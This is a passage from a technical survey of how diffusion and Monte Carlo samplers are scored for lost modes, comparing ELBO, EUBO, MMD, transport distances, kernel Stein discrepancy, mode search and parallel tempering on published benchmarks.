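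Those two values almost exactly match the theoretical predictions for lost modes. The mean-field ELBO is −3.690, and −log 40 is −3.689, so the Gaussian must have fit one mode nearly perfectly. The mixture's ELBO of −1.715 matches its error in log Z, and its reverse ESS is 1.000, as expected for a sampler that fits some modes exactly and omits the rest. Since e^(−1.715) is 0.18, the mixture covers about seven of the forty modes, yet it has the best ELBO of all the methods on this target.

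The same thing happens on a smaller scale in two dimensions, where Blessing and colleagues report that every method except the mean-field Gaussian found all the modes. The mixture method again has the best ELBO, −0.045, with an error in log Z of 0.044 and a reverse ESS of 1.000, but it ranks eighth of twelve by 2-Wasserstein distance. Its ELBO, log Z error and ESS are consistent with missing about 4% of the mass, or roughly two modes. Such a loss barely lowers EMC, which is still 0.986 when samples are spread equally over 38 of the 40 modes.

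DIS has the opposite profile. Its distances are close to what two batches of true samples would give at this sample size, but its ELBO is −181. Part of that may be path slack, but it could also be a real error of shape that the transport distance can't detect. Making every mode about 3.3 times too wide would by itself lower the ELBO by 181 nats, but would add only about 250 to the transport cost, which is less than the expected variation between batches. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

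### Scores taken from different moments

Taking the best value of each score separately means that one row of the table can describe several different samplers. The mean-field EUBO of 164.1 is the clearest case, because we can calculate what it should be. (This check is not in the paper.) For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ in d dimensions, the EUBO on the forty-mode target is

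(d/2) · (log σ² + v/σ² − 1) − log 40,

where v = 40²/3 + 1 ≈ 534 is the average squared coordinate of a target sample. With σ = 40 and d = 50, this is

25 · (7.378 + 0.334 − 1) − 3.689 = 164.1.

The formula also gives 3.02 in two dimensions, where the reported value is 3.09, and 667.5 in 200 dimensions, where it is 666.95. Small differences are expected because the exact value depends on the random means. The paper doesn't state the starting width for this target, only that it follows the target's known support, which makes 40 a natural choice. The reported EUBO also has a spread of 0.000 between seeds, as expected of an untrained model.

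The ELBO of −3.69 belongs to the trained Gaussian, and the EUBO of 164 almost certainly belongs to the untrained one. The transport score seems to come from a third point in training. Among copies of a single mode, a copy of the mode nearest the origin usually has the lowest transport score, roughly 45,000. The reported mean-field scores, 39,360 in the main results and 36,159 in the appendix, are too low for a copy of any single mode. SMC's score of 46,351 is consistent with a population that ended up in the mode nearest the origin.

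Blessing and colleagues instead attribute low EUBOs in collapsed models to the path slack in the other methods' scores. Slack does raise those scores, but it can't be the main explanation on the forty-mode target. A Gaussian that had copied one mode would have an EUBO above 20,000, while the largest value for any diffusion sampler, slack included, is 3,626. If all the scores came from the end of training, the collapsed Gaussian would therefore rank last. Blessing and colleagues were explaining results on the clothing pictures, where no similar calculation is possible because the target's entropy is unknown. They used the best-value rule there too, so both effects may have contributed.

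SMC's EUBO of 162 has a different cause. It is computed by starting from target samples and running the annealing backwards. If the MCMC steps barely move the points, the path weight reduces to γ(x)/p₀(x), the weight under the starting Gaussian, and the average logarithm of that weight is again about 164. The EUBO then reflects the starting distribution, regardless of which modes the final population occupies.

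Choosing the best value also favours numerical errors. An appendix lists an ELBO of 75.7 ± 175.8 for FAB, a normalizing flow trained using annealed importance sampling, on a 50-dimensional mixture of Student-t distributions. That target has log Z = 0, so no correct ELBO can be positive. The mean and spread would both result if one run in four gave about +380 and the others were near the −26.5 given in the main results.

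Picking the point in training with the best EUBO, MMD or transport distance requires samples from the target. Choi and colleagues, who use scores from the end of training, tested PIS and DDS on the same kind of 50-dimensional mixture as the earlier benchmark, with 2,000 samples and settings from earlier papers. Their transport distances were higher than the earlier benchmark's, at 16,426 compared with 10,495 for PIS and 6,883 compared with 5,551 for DDS. Both gaps are in the direction expected if picking the best point lowers the reported distance, but they don't cleanly measure that effect because the studies differ in other ways, such as the value of ε and perhaps the random means.

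### Settings that raise the ELBO and lose modes

Methods differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one has a better ELBO than another. Changing one setting of one method is more informative. Blessing and colleagues varied the width of the Gaussian from which a diffusion sampler starts. The results below are for the 50-dimensional mixture.

| Starting width | MCD: ELBO | MCD: EMC | DDS: ELBO | DDS: EMC |
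|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.29 | 0.187 | −6.05 | 0.187 |
| 10 | −87.5 | 0.658 | −6.95 | 0.260 |
| 30 | −442 | 0.961 | −10.6 | 0.941 |
| 60 | −878 | 0.994 | −15.6 | 0.992 |

An EMC of 0.187 corresponds to samples split equally between two modes. For both methods, every increase in width improves coverage and lowers the ELBO, so tuning the width by ELBO would select the narrowest setting, which loses 38 modes.

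Fitting the starting Gaussian to the target before training has an even stronger effect. For MCD, it raises the ELBO from −878 to −3.75 and lowers the EMC from 0.994 to zero. Letting MCD learn its starting Gaussian during training also gives much higher ELBOs, with EMCs between 0.19 and 0.38.

The ELBO and coverage can also fall together. The DDS network normally includes the gradient of log γ. Removing the gradient lowers the ELBO from −15.6 to −543 and the EMC from 0.992 to zero.

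One of these experiments shows a weakness of EMC, which assigns every draw to a mode, however far away the mode is. SMC has an EMC of zero with resampling and 0.986 without it. Blessing and colleagues conclude that dropping the resampling step avoids mode collapse entirely. But they also report a version with neither resampling nor MCMC moves, which only draws from the starting Gaussian, and it has an EMC of 0.987 and an ELBO of −32,034. The high EMC without resampling may therefore mean only that the points remained spread out.

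### Samplers that share one diffusion process

Choi and colleagues compare the ELBOs and EUBOs of samplers that train differently but share one diffusion process, which limits the problem of path slack. The basic version uses trajectory balance, a loss that averages the squared difference between the log path weight and a learned estimate of log Z over the sampler's own paths. On such paths, the expected gradient of this loss is proportional to that of the reverse KL. Improved versions also train on samples from SMC and on past samples, which they draw from a replay buffer in proportion to importance weights.

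The target is again a mixture of 40 Gaussians, and none of the samplers can use the gradient of log γ.

| | 2-D: ELBO | 2-D: EUBO | 2-D: Sinkhorn | 5-D: ELBO | 5-D: EUBO | 5-D: Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | −2.36 | 159 | 596 | −5.16 | 3,054 | 3,010 |
| Trajectory balance | −2.29 | 273 | 607 | −5.19 | 3,157 | 3,110 |
| With replay buffer | −2.37 | 0.88 | 6.5 | −4.48 | 1,183 | 2,814 |
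| With buffer and SMC | −2.44 | 0.89 | 6.5 | −11.46 | 2.3 | 83 |

In two dimensions, the ELBOs of DDS and the replay-buffer version differ by 0.01 nats, while their Sinkhorn distances differ by a factor of 92. Because log Z is zero, DDS's ELBO of −2.36 guarantees that its support contains at least e^(−2.36), or 9%, of the target's mass, which is almost four modes. But the coverage guarantee for the replay-buffer version is practically the same, so it can't distinguish the two samplers.

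In five dimensions, the ELBO is misleading. The version with both buffer and SMC has by far the best EUBO and Sinkhorn distance but the lowest ELBO in the table. The buffer alone gives the highest ELBO, but its EUBO and Sinkhorn distance show that it still misses much of the target. All four samplers use the same backward process, but this doesn't remove all the slack, because the paths they generate can differ from that process by different amounts. A sampler that has to steer paths to forty places in 64 steps may match it less well.

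On Many-Well in 32 dimensions, all three measures favour trajectory balance with the replay buffer over DDS. Its ELBO is 162.8 against 160.7 for DDS, its EUBO is 166.3 against 259, and its Sinkhorn distance is 23.0 against 29.6. The ELBOs differ by only about 2 nats, but a small difference in ELBO can correspond to a large loss of modes. The target consists of 16 independent pairs of coordinates, each with a deep and a shallow well, and the energy formula implies that each deep well holds about 85% of its pair's mass. A sampler stuck in the deep well of every pair would reach one mode out of 65,536 and miss 93% of the target's mass, yet its ELBO would drop by only about 2.7 nats.

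Dimension alone does not reliably predict difficulty. Basic trajectory balance collapses in five dimensions without the gradient, but with the gradient it has an MMD of 0.036 on the 50-dimensional mixture, close to the value for true samples. The new training methods are not always better than existing samplers. On the 50-dimensional Student-t mixture, SCLD, an existing sampler that combines SMC with a learned diffusion, has an MMD of 0.130, compared with 0.299 for the version with buffer and SMC.

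### When MMD and transport disagree

Blessing and colleagues found MMD and the 2-Wasserstein distance generally consistent across methods. But there are exceptions, and some are large.

On small pictures of handwritten digits, the two distances disagree about SMC. Its 2-Wasserstein score is the fourth best of twelve, but its MMD, at 1.168, is the second worst. Its EMC is 0.873, equivalent to about 7.5 equally common digits. EMC can be high even for poor pictures, and SMC's ELBO of −185 suggests that its draws fit badly, but that doesn't explain why the two distances disagree.

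The MMD values may be unreliable. With a Gaussian kernel, the average similarity within a set can't be more than about 1, so by the paper's formula MMD can't be more than about √2 (1.41). Yet on the clothing pictures the paper reports 1.556 for SMC and 1.538 for a related method, so the calculation there must have differed from the printed formula. The same may be true for the digits, which makes SMC's MMD weak evidence about its digits.

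MMD and Sinkhorn distance disagree in a way that is easier to interpret on the 64-dimensional Many-Well target. Lower is better for both. In Choi and colleagues' results, DDS has an MMD of 0.255 and a Sinkhorn distance of 66.4. The version with a buffer and SMC has an MMD about six times lower, at 0.043, but a slightly higher Sinkhorn distance, at 68.6. Most of the other samplers, but not all, also rank in opposite orders on the two metrics. Conventional SMC has a fairly good MMD, 0.090, but the worst Sinkhorn distance, 75.8.

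The paper does not explain this result, but the number of modes may explain it. With 32 pairs of wells, the target has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, modes, so most draws from a perfect sampler would have no partner in their own mode among 2,000 target samples. Two independent true samples sit in different wells in 8.4 of the 32 pairs on average. Each difference adds about 12 to the squared distance between them, so random pairing gives an average of about 101. A sampler stuck in the deep well of every pair differs from a true sample in only 5 pairs on average, which gives about 60. Finding the best matching lowers the first figure but not the second, yet with too few samples the collapsed sampler can still score as well as a perfect one.

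This estimate leaves out the other 32 coordinates, so it doesn't predict the published scores. It fits the 32-dimensional result, where the modes are few enough for a good draw to have a match, and the Sinkhorn distance is lower for the sampler with better coverage. MMD doesn't have this problem because it averages over all pairs of draws instead of matching them.

The pattern also appears in *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges*, which encodes continuous targets as bit strings. On a ten-dimensional Many-Well, trajectory balance trained on the sampler's own paths gives an MMD of 0.15 and a Sinkhorn distance of 1.37. Adding a replay buffer and MCMC lowers the MMD to 0.04 but the Sinkhorn distance only to 1.36. Like the MMD, the EUBO falls, from 57.5 to 52.8.

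In the same paper, the EUBO agrees with the Sinkhorn distance rather than the MMD in one case on a four-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians. The paper also tests samplers trained with the log-variance loss, which penalises the variance of the log path weights. Adding the buffer and MCMC to this loss lowers the Sinkhorn distance from 2,266 to 1,070 and the EUBO from 78 to 13, but it raises the MMD from 0.42 to 0.65 and lowers the ELBO from −2.6 to −12.4. Samples between the modes could explain these results, because they are close enough to the modes to keep the Sinkhorn distance down, but a fairly narrow kernel gives them little similarity to any target sample.

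### Lattices and sequences

The Ising model at low temperature is a particularly clean test, because nearly all the mass is in two configurations. At an inverse temperature of 1.2, *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* reports these results for the log-variance loss:

| | ELBO | EUBO | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's own paths | 614.42 | 1,726 | 127 |
| With replay buffer | 615.07 | 615.12 | 0.02 |

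The collapsed sampler has lost half of the target. Its ELBO is 0.65 nats lower, close to the predicted log 2 = 0.69, but a reader could easily mistake that difference for noise in a score of more than 600. For the other sampler, the two bounds are 0.05 nats apart, so at most about 0.11 of the target's mass is missing. This limit can be calculated without knowing log Z.

An average over several runs can be far from the result of every individual run. With a replay buffer, trajectory balance has a Sinkhorn distance of 51 ± 62 on this target. That mean and standard deviation would result if two of five runs collapsed, with a distance of 127, and the other three were almost perfect. For targets with a few modes, the number of collapsed runs is more informative than the mean.

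A collapsed sampler can also estimate some physical quantities accurately. The Potts model generalises the Ising model to more than two spin values, and with three values it has three main configurations at low temperature. Samplers that collapsed to one of them have a magnetisation error of about 0.95 but a correlation error of 0.01 or less, as low as that of the sampler that kept all three. The likely reason is that, by symmetry, neighbouring spins agree equally often whichever value dominates, so their correlation is the same in each mode.

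Some targets are so easy that different samplers score almost the same. Choi and colleagues trained models that assemble small molecules from building blocks, with only 58,765 possible molecules. Across six training schemes, the ELBOs range from 21.587 to 21.591 and the EUBOs from 21.604 to 21.607. The gap between EUBO and ELBO is so small that each scheme misses at most about 0.07 of the target's mass. On RNA sequences of length 14, with 268 million possibilities, the gaps are between 2.5 and 3 nats, and the same bound allows a missing mass of 0.8 or more.

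### Finding the right weights for two modes

Most of these mixtures have equal mode weights, so a sampler can get the weights right by symmetry alone. The two-Gaussian test by Grenioux and colleagues prevents this by using weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Each Gaussian is wide in the directions where the other is narrow. The means are at (−a, …, −a) and (a, …, a), so experimenters can increase the separation a and the dimension d independently to find where each sampler fails. With 8,192 independent draws, a perfect sampler's estimate of the larger weight would typically be off by about 0.004, whereas a sampler confined to one mode is off by at least 1/3.

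| Sampler | Where it breaks |
|---|---|
| Local MCMC | as soon as a barrier separates the modes |
| Gaussian fitted by reverse KL | always collapses |
| Normalizing flow fitted by reverse KL | beyond the lowest separations and dimensions |
| Importance sampling from one Gaussian | as either separation or dimension grows |
| Importance sampling from a flow trained on true samples | mainly as the dimension grows |
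| DDS | when separation and dimension grow together |
| SMC | when both grow further |
| Replica exchange | when both grow further, but more slowly than SMC |
| SLIPS | least affected in the highest dimensions |

Replica exchange runs MCMC chains at many temperatures in parallel and swaps their states. It declined more slowly than SMC but used about 20 times as much computation, so the comparison is not fair. SLIPS is a diffusion sampler that estimates its drift by running MCMC at each step instead of training a network.

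Grenioux and colleagues suggest that SLIPS does well because its intermediate distributions keep the mode weights of the target, while those of ordinary annealing do not. A simple case shows how large the difference can be. If one raises a mixture of two separated Gaussians to the power β, a mode with weight w and standard deviation s in d dimensions gets a new weight proportional to

w^β · s^(d(1−β)).

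In 50 dimensions, a mode 10% wider than an equally weighted one has about 11 times its mass at β = ½. The sampler has to move the excess mass back to the narrower mode as β rises to 1, while the barrier between the modes grows. MCMC moves rarely cross the barrier, so SMC has to correct the weights by resampling, which becomes unreliable in high dimensions.

The authors acknowledge that the comparison is limited because they tuned each method using true samples, which nobody would have in practice, and matched the computing budgets only roughly. They present the results as showing how each kind of sampler fails, not as a ranking.

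### From synthetic targets to real ones

Grenioux and colleagues argue that a method that fails on two Gaussians is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem. This seems right when the real target also has well-separated modes. Success on two Gaussians is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a harder problem, because the test leaves out heavy tails and complicated shapes within a mode, and it has only two modes, whose positions the experimenters know.

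Synthetic targets also give the experimenter information that helps the sampler. Blessing and colleagues set the starting width of their samplers from the known extent of the mixture, and their experiments show that this choice determines how many modes a diffusion sampler keeps. For real targets, where the ELBO is the only available score, they searched over widths of 0.1, 1 and 10. In the mixture experiments, the ELBO was best at the narrowest starting width. They also let MCD learn its starting Gaussian on the real targets, but kept it fixed on the multimodal ones because learning it led to collapse. Good coverage on the mixture is therefore not evidence of good coverage with the settings used for real data.

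However, most of that benchmark's real targets probably have only one mode. Four of the seven are logistic regressions. The log-likelihood of a logistic regression is a concave function of its coefficients, and so is the logarithm of a Gaussian prior, so their sum has a single peak. The pine-sapling model has a concave log density for the same reason. On such targets a low ELBO reflects poor shape, path slack or numerical trouble, not a missing mode. The two best ELBOs for the breast-cancer regression are 121 and 40, and missing modes can't explain any of that gap. The Gaussian-mixture method often has the best ELBO on these real targets, but we can't infer from this how it would handle several modes. On the synthetic target with forty modes, it kept about seven.

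## Checking for lost modes without samples from the target

The EUBO, the Sinkhorn distance and MMD all need samples from the target, which are what the sampler is built to produce. On a new problem, one usually has only the formula γ, its gradient and the sampler's draws. These are enough to test the draws against the gradient, to search γ for modes and count the draws in each, or to run a slower sampler as a reference.

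### Kernel Stein discrepancy

The gradient of log γ is called the score, s(x) = ∇ log γ(x). It equals the gradient of log π, because log Z is a constant. For any smooth vector-valued function g that does not grow too fast, Stein's identity holds:

E_π( s(x) · g(x) + ∇ · g(x) ) = 0.

In one dimension, the expression in the brackets is the derivative of π(x)g(x), divided by π(x). Its average under π is therefore the integral of that derivative, which is zero because πg vanishes at both ends. For a standard Gaussian, s(x) = −x, and g(x) = x gives E(1 − x²) = 0, which means that the variance is 1. A sampler with a standard deviation of 1.3 would give −0.69.

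A Stein discrepancy is the largest violation of the identity over a chosen class of functions g. If a kernel k generates the class, the answer has a closed form, the squared kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD):

KSD² = E_q( s(x)·s(x′) k + s(x)·∇′k + s(x′)·∇k + ∇·∇′k ),

where x and x′ are independent draws from the sampler, k stands for k(x, x′), and ∇′ is the gradient with respect to x′. This is an MMD with a special kernel whose average under the target is zero, so the terms that would need target samples drop out. It takes one gradient per draw and about n² kernel evaluations. As Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026), in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, note, Stein discrepancies are now widely used to measure sample quality.

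In *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, Gorham and Mackey (2017) recommend computing the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) with the inverse multiquadric kernel, k = (1 + ‖x − x′‖²)^(−1/2). They proved that, for targets including mixtures of Gaussians with a shared covariance, the KSD with this kernel tends to zero only if the samples converge to the target. A Gaussian kernel does not have this property in three or more dimensions. They also tested a target with two peaks three standard deviations apart, and the KSD stayed well above zero when all the draws came from one peak.

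### What happens when the peaks are further apart

Take the two-peak target again, with peaks at 0 and 10 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Its score is

s(x) = −x + 10 r(x), where r(x) = 1 / (1 + (7/3) e^(50 − 10x))

is the probability that a target sample at x came from the right peak. Even at x = 3, well out towards the right peak, r is about 10⁻⁹. The score there is −3 to seven decimal places, just as if the right peak did not exist. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, derive the same formula for two general Gaussians, and show that the mode weights vanish from the score as the peaks separate.

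The effect on the KSD follows from applying Stein's identity to the sampler itself. Writing s_q for the gradient of log q, the violation for a given g is E_q((s − s_q) · g). With the recommended kernel, g is never larger than 1, so

KSD ≤ E_q ‖s − s_q‖.

For any sampler that gets the shape of both peaks right, this bound is about 0.00001 times the missing mass, whether the mass is missing through support loss or weight misallocation.

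The table gives the bound for the sampler that draws only from the left peak. By a rough calculation, the estimate of KSD² from n draws has a random error of about 1.3/n. The last column gives the number of draws at which this error falls to the size of the signal.

| Distance between peaks | Largest possible KSD | Draws needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 0.000003 | 150 billion |

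In simulations for *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) drew 1,000 points from one of two equal peaks and tested them with the KSD at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Once the peaks were six or more standard deviations apart, the test rejected the sample about 5% of the time, as often as it would reject a sample drawn correctly from the whole target.

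These results are consistent with the convergence theorem, which concerns a fixed target and doesn't specify how small the KSD must be before the samples are good. Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that the constants linking KSD to sample quality can grow exponentially with the distance between modes. They also tried Gaussian and inverse multiquadric kernels at five widths each, and the best g was almost zero every time, so the problem is not just a badly chosen bandwidth.

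Minimising the KSD can even introduce wrong mode weights. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) describes a procedure that selects 300 of 3,000 points to make the KSD small, and the selected points had the wrong mode proportions.

In the forty-mode example, samplers A and B both have a KSD close to zero. Only C, which has lost no modes, has a KSD noticeably above zero.

### Proposed repairs

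Other checks share this difficulty with the KSD. At x = 3, removing the right peak changes γ by less than one part in a billion. A check that evaluates γ and its derivatives only at the sampler's draws therefore cannot detect the loss of a distant mode, however it uses the values. Weight misallocation is easier to detect, because the values of γ at draws from both peaks reveal the peaks' relative heights, which the score discards.

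Wenliang and Kanagawa suggest adding noise to the draws so that some land between the modes, and flattening the target to π^β to match. They choose the β that fits the noisy draws best, then take the largest KSD over all noise levels. This version responds more strongly to isolated modes, but in their tests it could not reliably identify the correct weights. It is also zero between two Gaussians of different widths, so they recommend it only as a supplement to the ordinary KSD.

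*Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Afzali, Muthukumarana and Wang, 2025) multiplies the expression in Stein's identity by a weight ω(x) that depends on |log π(x)|. The method was used to fit models to data, not to check samplers. When 10% or 20% of a dataset was moved to a separate peak, the method found the second peak and the ordinary KSD did not. However, the proof that the weighted expression still averages to zero seems to be wrong. Integrating by parts leaves the extra term −E_π(g · ∇ω), so a perfect sampler can get a positive score. The paper also says that the normalizing constant Z cancels, but the weight depends on Z because adding a constant to log π does not rescale |log π| by a common factor.

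Liu, Duncan and Gandy instead move the draws by proposing jumps from one mode towards another and accepting or rejecting them with a Metropolis rule, so draws that follow the target still do so afterwards. If the weights of the modes are wrong, the jumps distort the shape of the sample within each mode, and the KSD can detect that. The jumps have to land slightly off-centre, because an exact translation from one peak to the other would leave the shapes intact.

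This raised the power from about 5% to nearly 100% for two Gaussians six units apart. In a harder problem, locating sensors from noisy distances, one MCMC setting clearly missed some modes. The ordinary KSD test rejected none of the 10 runs with that setting, and the best version of the jump test rejected eight. But the jumps need the location and curvature of every mode, which Liu, Duncan and Gandy find by running an optimiser from many starting points. They warn that this can be extremely difficult in high dimensions.

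*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a diffusion model can learn the right mixture weights if the scores of noisier versions of the target depend on those weights. This suggests another way to check for lost modes, but those models learn from data. When only γ is available, the score of the noised target is an intractable integral, so the result does not yet give a usable check.

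### Searching for the modes directly

If detecting a lost mode requires evaluating γ away from the draws, one can skip the KSD and search for modes directly. Xu argues that this should take much less computation than retraining, because detection requires only one point in each missed mode and an estimate of the mode's size. The check has four steps.

1. **Find the modes.** Start an optimiser from R widely scattered points and climb log γ from each. Then refine the end points with Newton steps, which use second derivatives. Without this refinement, searches that belonged to the same mode could stop about 18 units apart, many of them at saddle points.
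2. **Estimate each mode's mass.** Treat the mode as a Gaussian with the height and curvature of γ at the peak xⱼ. If Aⱼ is minus the matrix of second derivatives of log γ there, the mass is mⱼ = γ(xⱼ) · (2π)^(d/2) / √(det Aⱼ). Dividing by the total over all the modes found gives the estimated weight p̂ⱼ.
3. **Assign the sampler's draws.** Each draw goes to the nearest peak, allowing for the peaks' different widths. The share of draws in mode j is q̂ⱼ.
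4. **Add up the shortfalls.** The estimated missing mass is M̂ = Σⱼ max(p̂ⱼ − q̂ⱼ, 0).

On the two-peak target, the second step gives masses of exactly 7 and 3. Real modes are not Gaussian, but an error that multiplies every mass by the same factor cancels when the masses are normalized into weights. Xu proves that if the factors all lie within a fraction η of a common value, the error in M̂ is at most 2η/(1 − η). For η = 0.05, this bound is about 0.11.

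The check uses neither Z nor q(x), so it covers both parts of the missing mass and works for a diffusion sampler that outputs only points. When Xu's sampler had entered only one of 32 modes, the check was off by less than 0.003.

For comparison, Xu ran a tuned version of annealed Monte Carlo, which estimates the support loss from the gap between normalising constants. The compute figures below are fractions of the compute used to train the sampler.

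| Target, 16 dimensions | Mode search: cost | Mode search: error | Annealed: cost | Annealed: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gaussians | 2.7% | 0.018 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| Eight Gaussians, longer search | 10.4% | 0.0001 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| Many-Well | 2.7% | 0.0014 | 281.7% | 0.0080 |
| Many-Well, rotated and stretched | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 281.7% | 0.111 |

These percentages depend on how long training took. For the diffusion sampler, which took longer to train, the percentage was 0.55% for a search with the same number of starts.

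They also grow with dimension, because computing a full matrix of second derivatives in d dimensions takes about d gradient-like calculations. On Many-Well, the check's running time rose from 2.7% of training time in 16 dimensions to 18.7% in 128, while the error stayed below 0.002. Xu extrapolates that the check would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions. But all these targets had only 32 modes. The 64-dimensional Many-Well that Choi and colleagues use has about 4.3 billion, too many for any search to list one by one.

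### When the search misses something

A search that has missed modes can give an answer that is too high or too low, so Xu adds a test of whether the search has finished. The test compares the results from all R starts with those from a quarter of them. It warns if the full set finds at least 10% more modes or 10% more mass, or if modes that only one start reached hold at least 5% of the mass.

Xu ran the check in 60 configurations across three targets, four search lengths and five random seeds. The test cleared 16 of them, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. This result depends heavily on the length of the search. All 13 clearances from the longest search, with 1,024 starts, were accurate, but one of the three from shorter searches was wrong. The test also gave unnecessary warnings, including in all five runs on the rotated target with 256 starts, where the average error was 0.0008.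 Xu did not calibrate the thresholds on separate targets.

If a single start reaches a given mode with probability α, all R starts miss it with probability (1 − α)^R. With 1,024 starts, that probability is 36% for α = 0.001 and 90% for α = 0.0001. The test for completeness can't detect the missing mode either, since it compares only what the searches found. Because α has no fixed relation to a mode's weight, the missing mode could hold most of the target's probability mass.

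The check also needs a long search to confirm that no modes are missing. On the eight Gaussians, it estimated a perfect sampler's missing mass at 0.098 with 256 starts and 0.006 with 1,024. The check does not apply to discrete targets such as the Ising model because it needs second derivatives.

Xu then tried a physical system, a cluster of 13 atoms with Lennard-Jones forces, which attract atoms at moderate distances and repel them at short ones. The cluster has about 1,500 stable arrangements. Five searches, each with 6,000 starts, found between 413 and 446 of these arrangements, always including the lowest-energy one.

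Moving or rotating the whole cluster does not change its energy, so six of the curvatures are zero and the formula for the mass divides by zero. This problem was fixable, because chemists have a standard correction that treats those six directions separately.

Temperature was a worse problem. At an inverse temperature β of 8 or more, the lowest-energy arrangement has practically all the weight, so there are no other modes to lose. At β = 5 several arrangements share the weight, and a search with 500 starts captured 63% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between searches. At β = 3 or below, it captured under 4%. Even these figures are too high, because they are shares of the weight that 6,000 starts found and omit any arrangements that no start found. At high temperature the heavy modes are broad and shallow, and the optimiser seldom ended in them, although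 Xu had expected the heaviest modes to be easy to find.

At every temperature tested, the target therefore either had only one mode or could not be searched reliably. This is just one cluster, but Xu tried the method on no other rugged physical landscape, so the good results above are evidence only about targets with a few dozen well-separated modes.

### Parallel tempering as a reference

Parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, can supply reference mode weights without curvature estimates. It runs a chain for each of several flattened targets, proportional to γ^β, with β between 0 and 1. The chains with small β cross easily between modes. From time to time, two chains at β₁ and β₂, in states x₁ and x₂, propose to swap states, and accept with probability

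min(1, (γ(x₂)/γ(x₁))^(β₁ − β₂)).

The swaps pass states from new modes down to the chain at β = 1, which in the long run visits each mode in proportion to its weight. This chain's states can also serve as target samples for the EUBO, MMD or a transport distance. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025) uses 100,000 samples from a 60-chain run as the ground truth for a small particle system. Compared with that ground truth, a diffusion sampler split its samples between two modes in the wrong proportions, while versions with a Metropolis correction got the proportions right.

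Xu compared parallel tempering with the mode search on a Many-Well sampler whose missing mass was 0.9854. The mode search estimated 0.9855 with the equivalent of about 840,000 evaluations of γ. Parallel tempering at 16 temperatures estimated 0.9732 after 4.4 million evaluations and 0.9854 after 13 million, about 16 times as many as the mode search used. However, this target's evenly shaped modes suit the mode search particularly well.

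Harder targets can require many more evaluations. *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls parallel tempering the gold standard among sampling methods. With the paper's settings, parallel tempering uses as many as 537 million evaluations for 4,096 samples, or about 131,000 per sample. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) explains that the method is slow because a new independent sample has to arise at the highest temperature and then travel down to the lowest.

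Parallel tempering can also miss modes, especially narrow ones. Suppose a 50-dimensional target has two equally weighted Gaussian modes, with one mode half as wide as the other. By the formula for flattened mixtures, at β = 0.1 the narrow mode has about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the wide mode's mass. The hot chains would practically never enter it, and a run that started elsewhere could look converged without it. It helps to start chains from different places, including modes found by an optimiser and the sampler's own draws. If the chains disagree about the modes' weights, the reference isn't ready to use.

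### Why no finite check can certify a sampler

A check that can only evaluate γ cannot rule out an unseen mode, however many points it searches. Grenioux and colleagues note that finding every local maximum of a general function is NP-hard, but even unlimited computing speed would not remove this more basic limit.

Suppose a check evaluates γ and its derivatives at N points and concludes that a sampler has lost no modes. We can add to γ a smooth bump that is zero outside a small ball containing none of those points, and tall enough to hold 99 times γ's original mass. Every value and derivative the check computed stays the same, so it reaches the same conclusion about the new target, but the sampler now misses at least 99% of the mass. The argument also works if the check chooses each point based on earlier results, because identical results lead to the same next point.

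Xu proves a version with a Gaussian bump, which is nonzero everywhere. This version requires that the check use finite-precision values and that the bump be far enough from every evaluated point for its effect to be lost in rounding.

High-dimensional space has a vast amount of room for such a bump. In the forty-mode example, nearly all of a mode's mass lies within 10 units of its centre. If an extra mode were exactly zero beyond that distance, a billion evaluations could rule out its centre from only about 10⁻⁴⁹ of the volume of the cube that contains the means. Searches succeed in practice because the modes of most targets have long slopes that an optimiser can follow from far away. Relying on a search therefore assumes that the target has such slopes, and evaluating γ at finitely many points cannot confirm this.

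### What can still be established

These checks can show conclusively that a sampler has missed a mode, but not that it has found every mode. If an optimiser finds a peak with substantial mass and none of the sampler's 2,000 draws are near it, the sampler has a fault, even if other modes remain undiscovered.

With one precaution, Xu's estimate also becomes a lower bound. Suppose the listed modes contain all the sampler's draws but only a share P of the target's mass. The true weight of mode j is then P p̂ⱼ, and the true missing mass is

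M = (1 − P) + Σⱼ max(P p̂ⱼ − q̂ⱼ, 0) ≥ M̂.

Replacing p̂ⱼ by P p̂ⱼ lowers the sum by at most 1 − P, and the unlisted modes add that amount back. So M̂ can be too high only because of errors in the local masses or chance variation in the counts. In Xu's example of an overestimate, the sampler visits a mode that the search misses. Starting extra searches from the sampler's draws would usually add such a mode to the list.

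Any claim to have found every mode depends on an assumption, which should be stated with the result. If every mode that matters attracts at least 0.3% of random starts, 1,024 starts have less than a 5% chance of missing any particular one. If log γ is concave, there is only one mode to find. If the target has a known symmetry, such as the Ising model's symmetry under flipping every spin, the sampler's draws must be evenly divided between the mirrored states, and checking this requires neither target samples nor a search. An independent upper bound on log Z is the most useful because, combined with the ELBO, it limits the target mass outside the sampler's support, even where nobody has evaluated γ.

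## Molecular and lattice simulations, where the truth is expensive

Most real problems on which researchers test generative samplers come from physics and chemistry, where theory supplies the formula for γ. For a molecule, standard formulas called force fields give the energy U in γ(x) = e^(−βU(x)). The modes are physical states, such as the folded and unfolded forms of a protein, and their weights determine free energies. If p_F is the weight of the folded state, the folding free energy is

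ΔG = −k_BT · log( p_F / (1 − p_F) ),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature.

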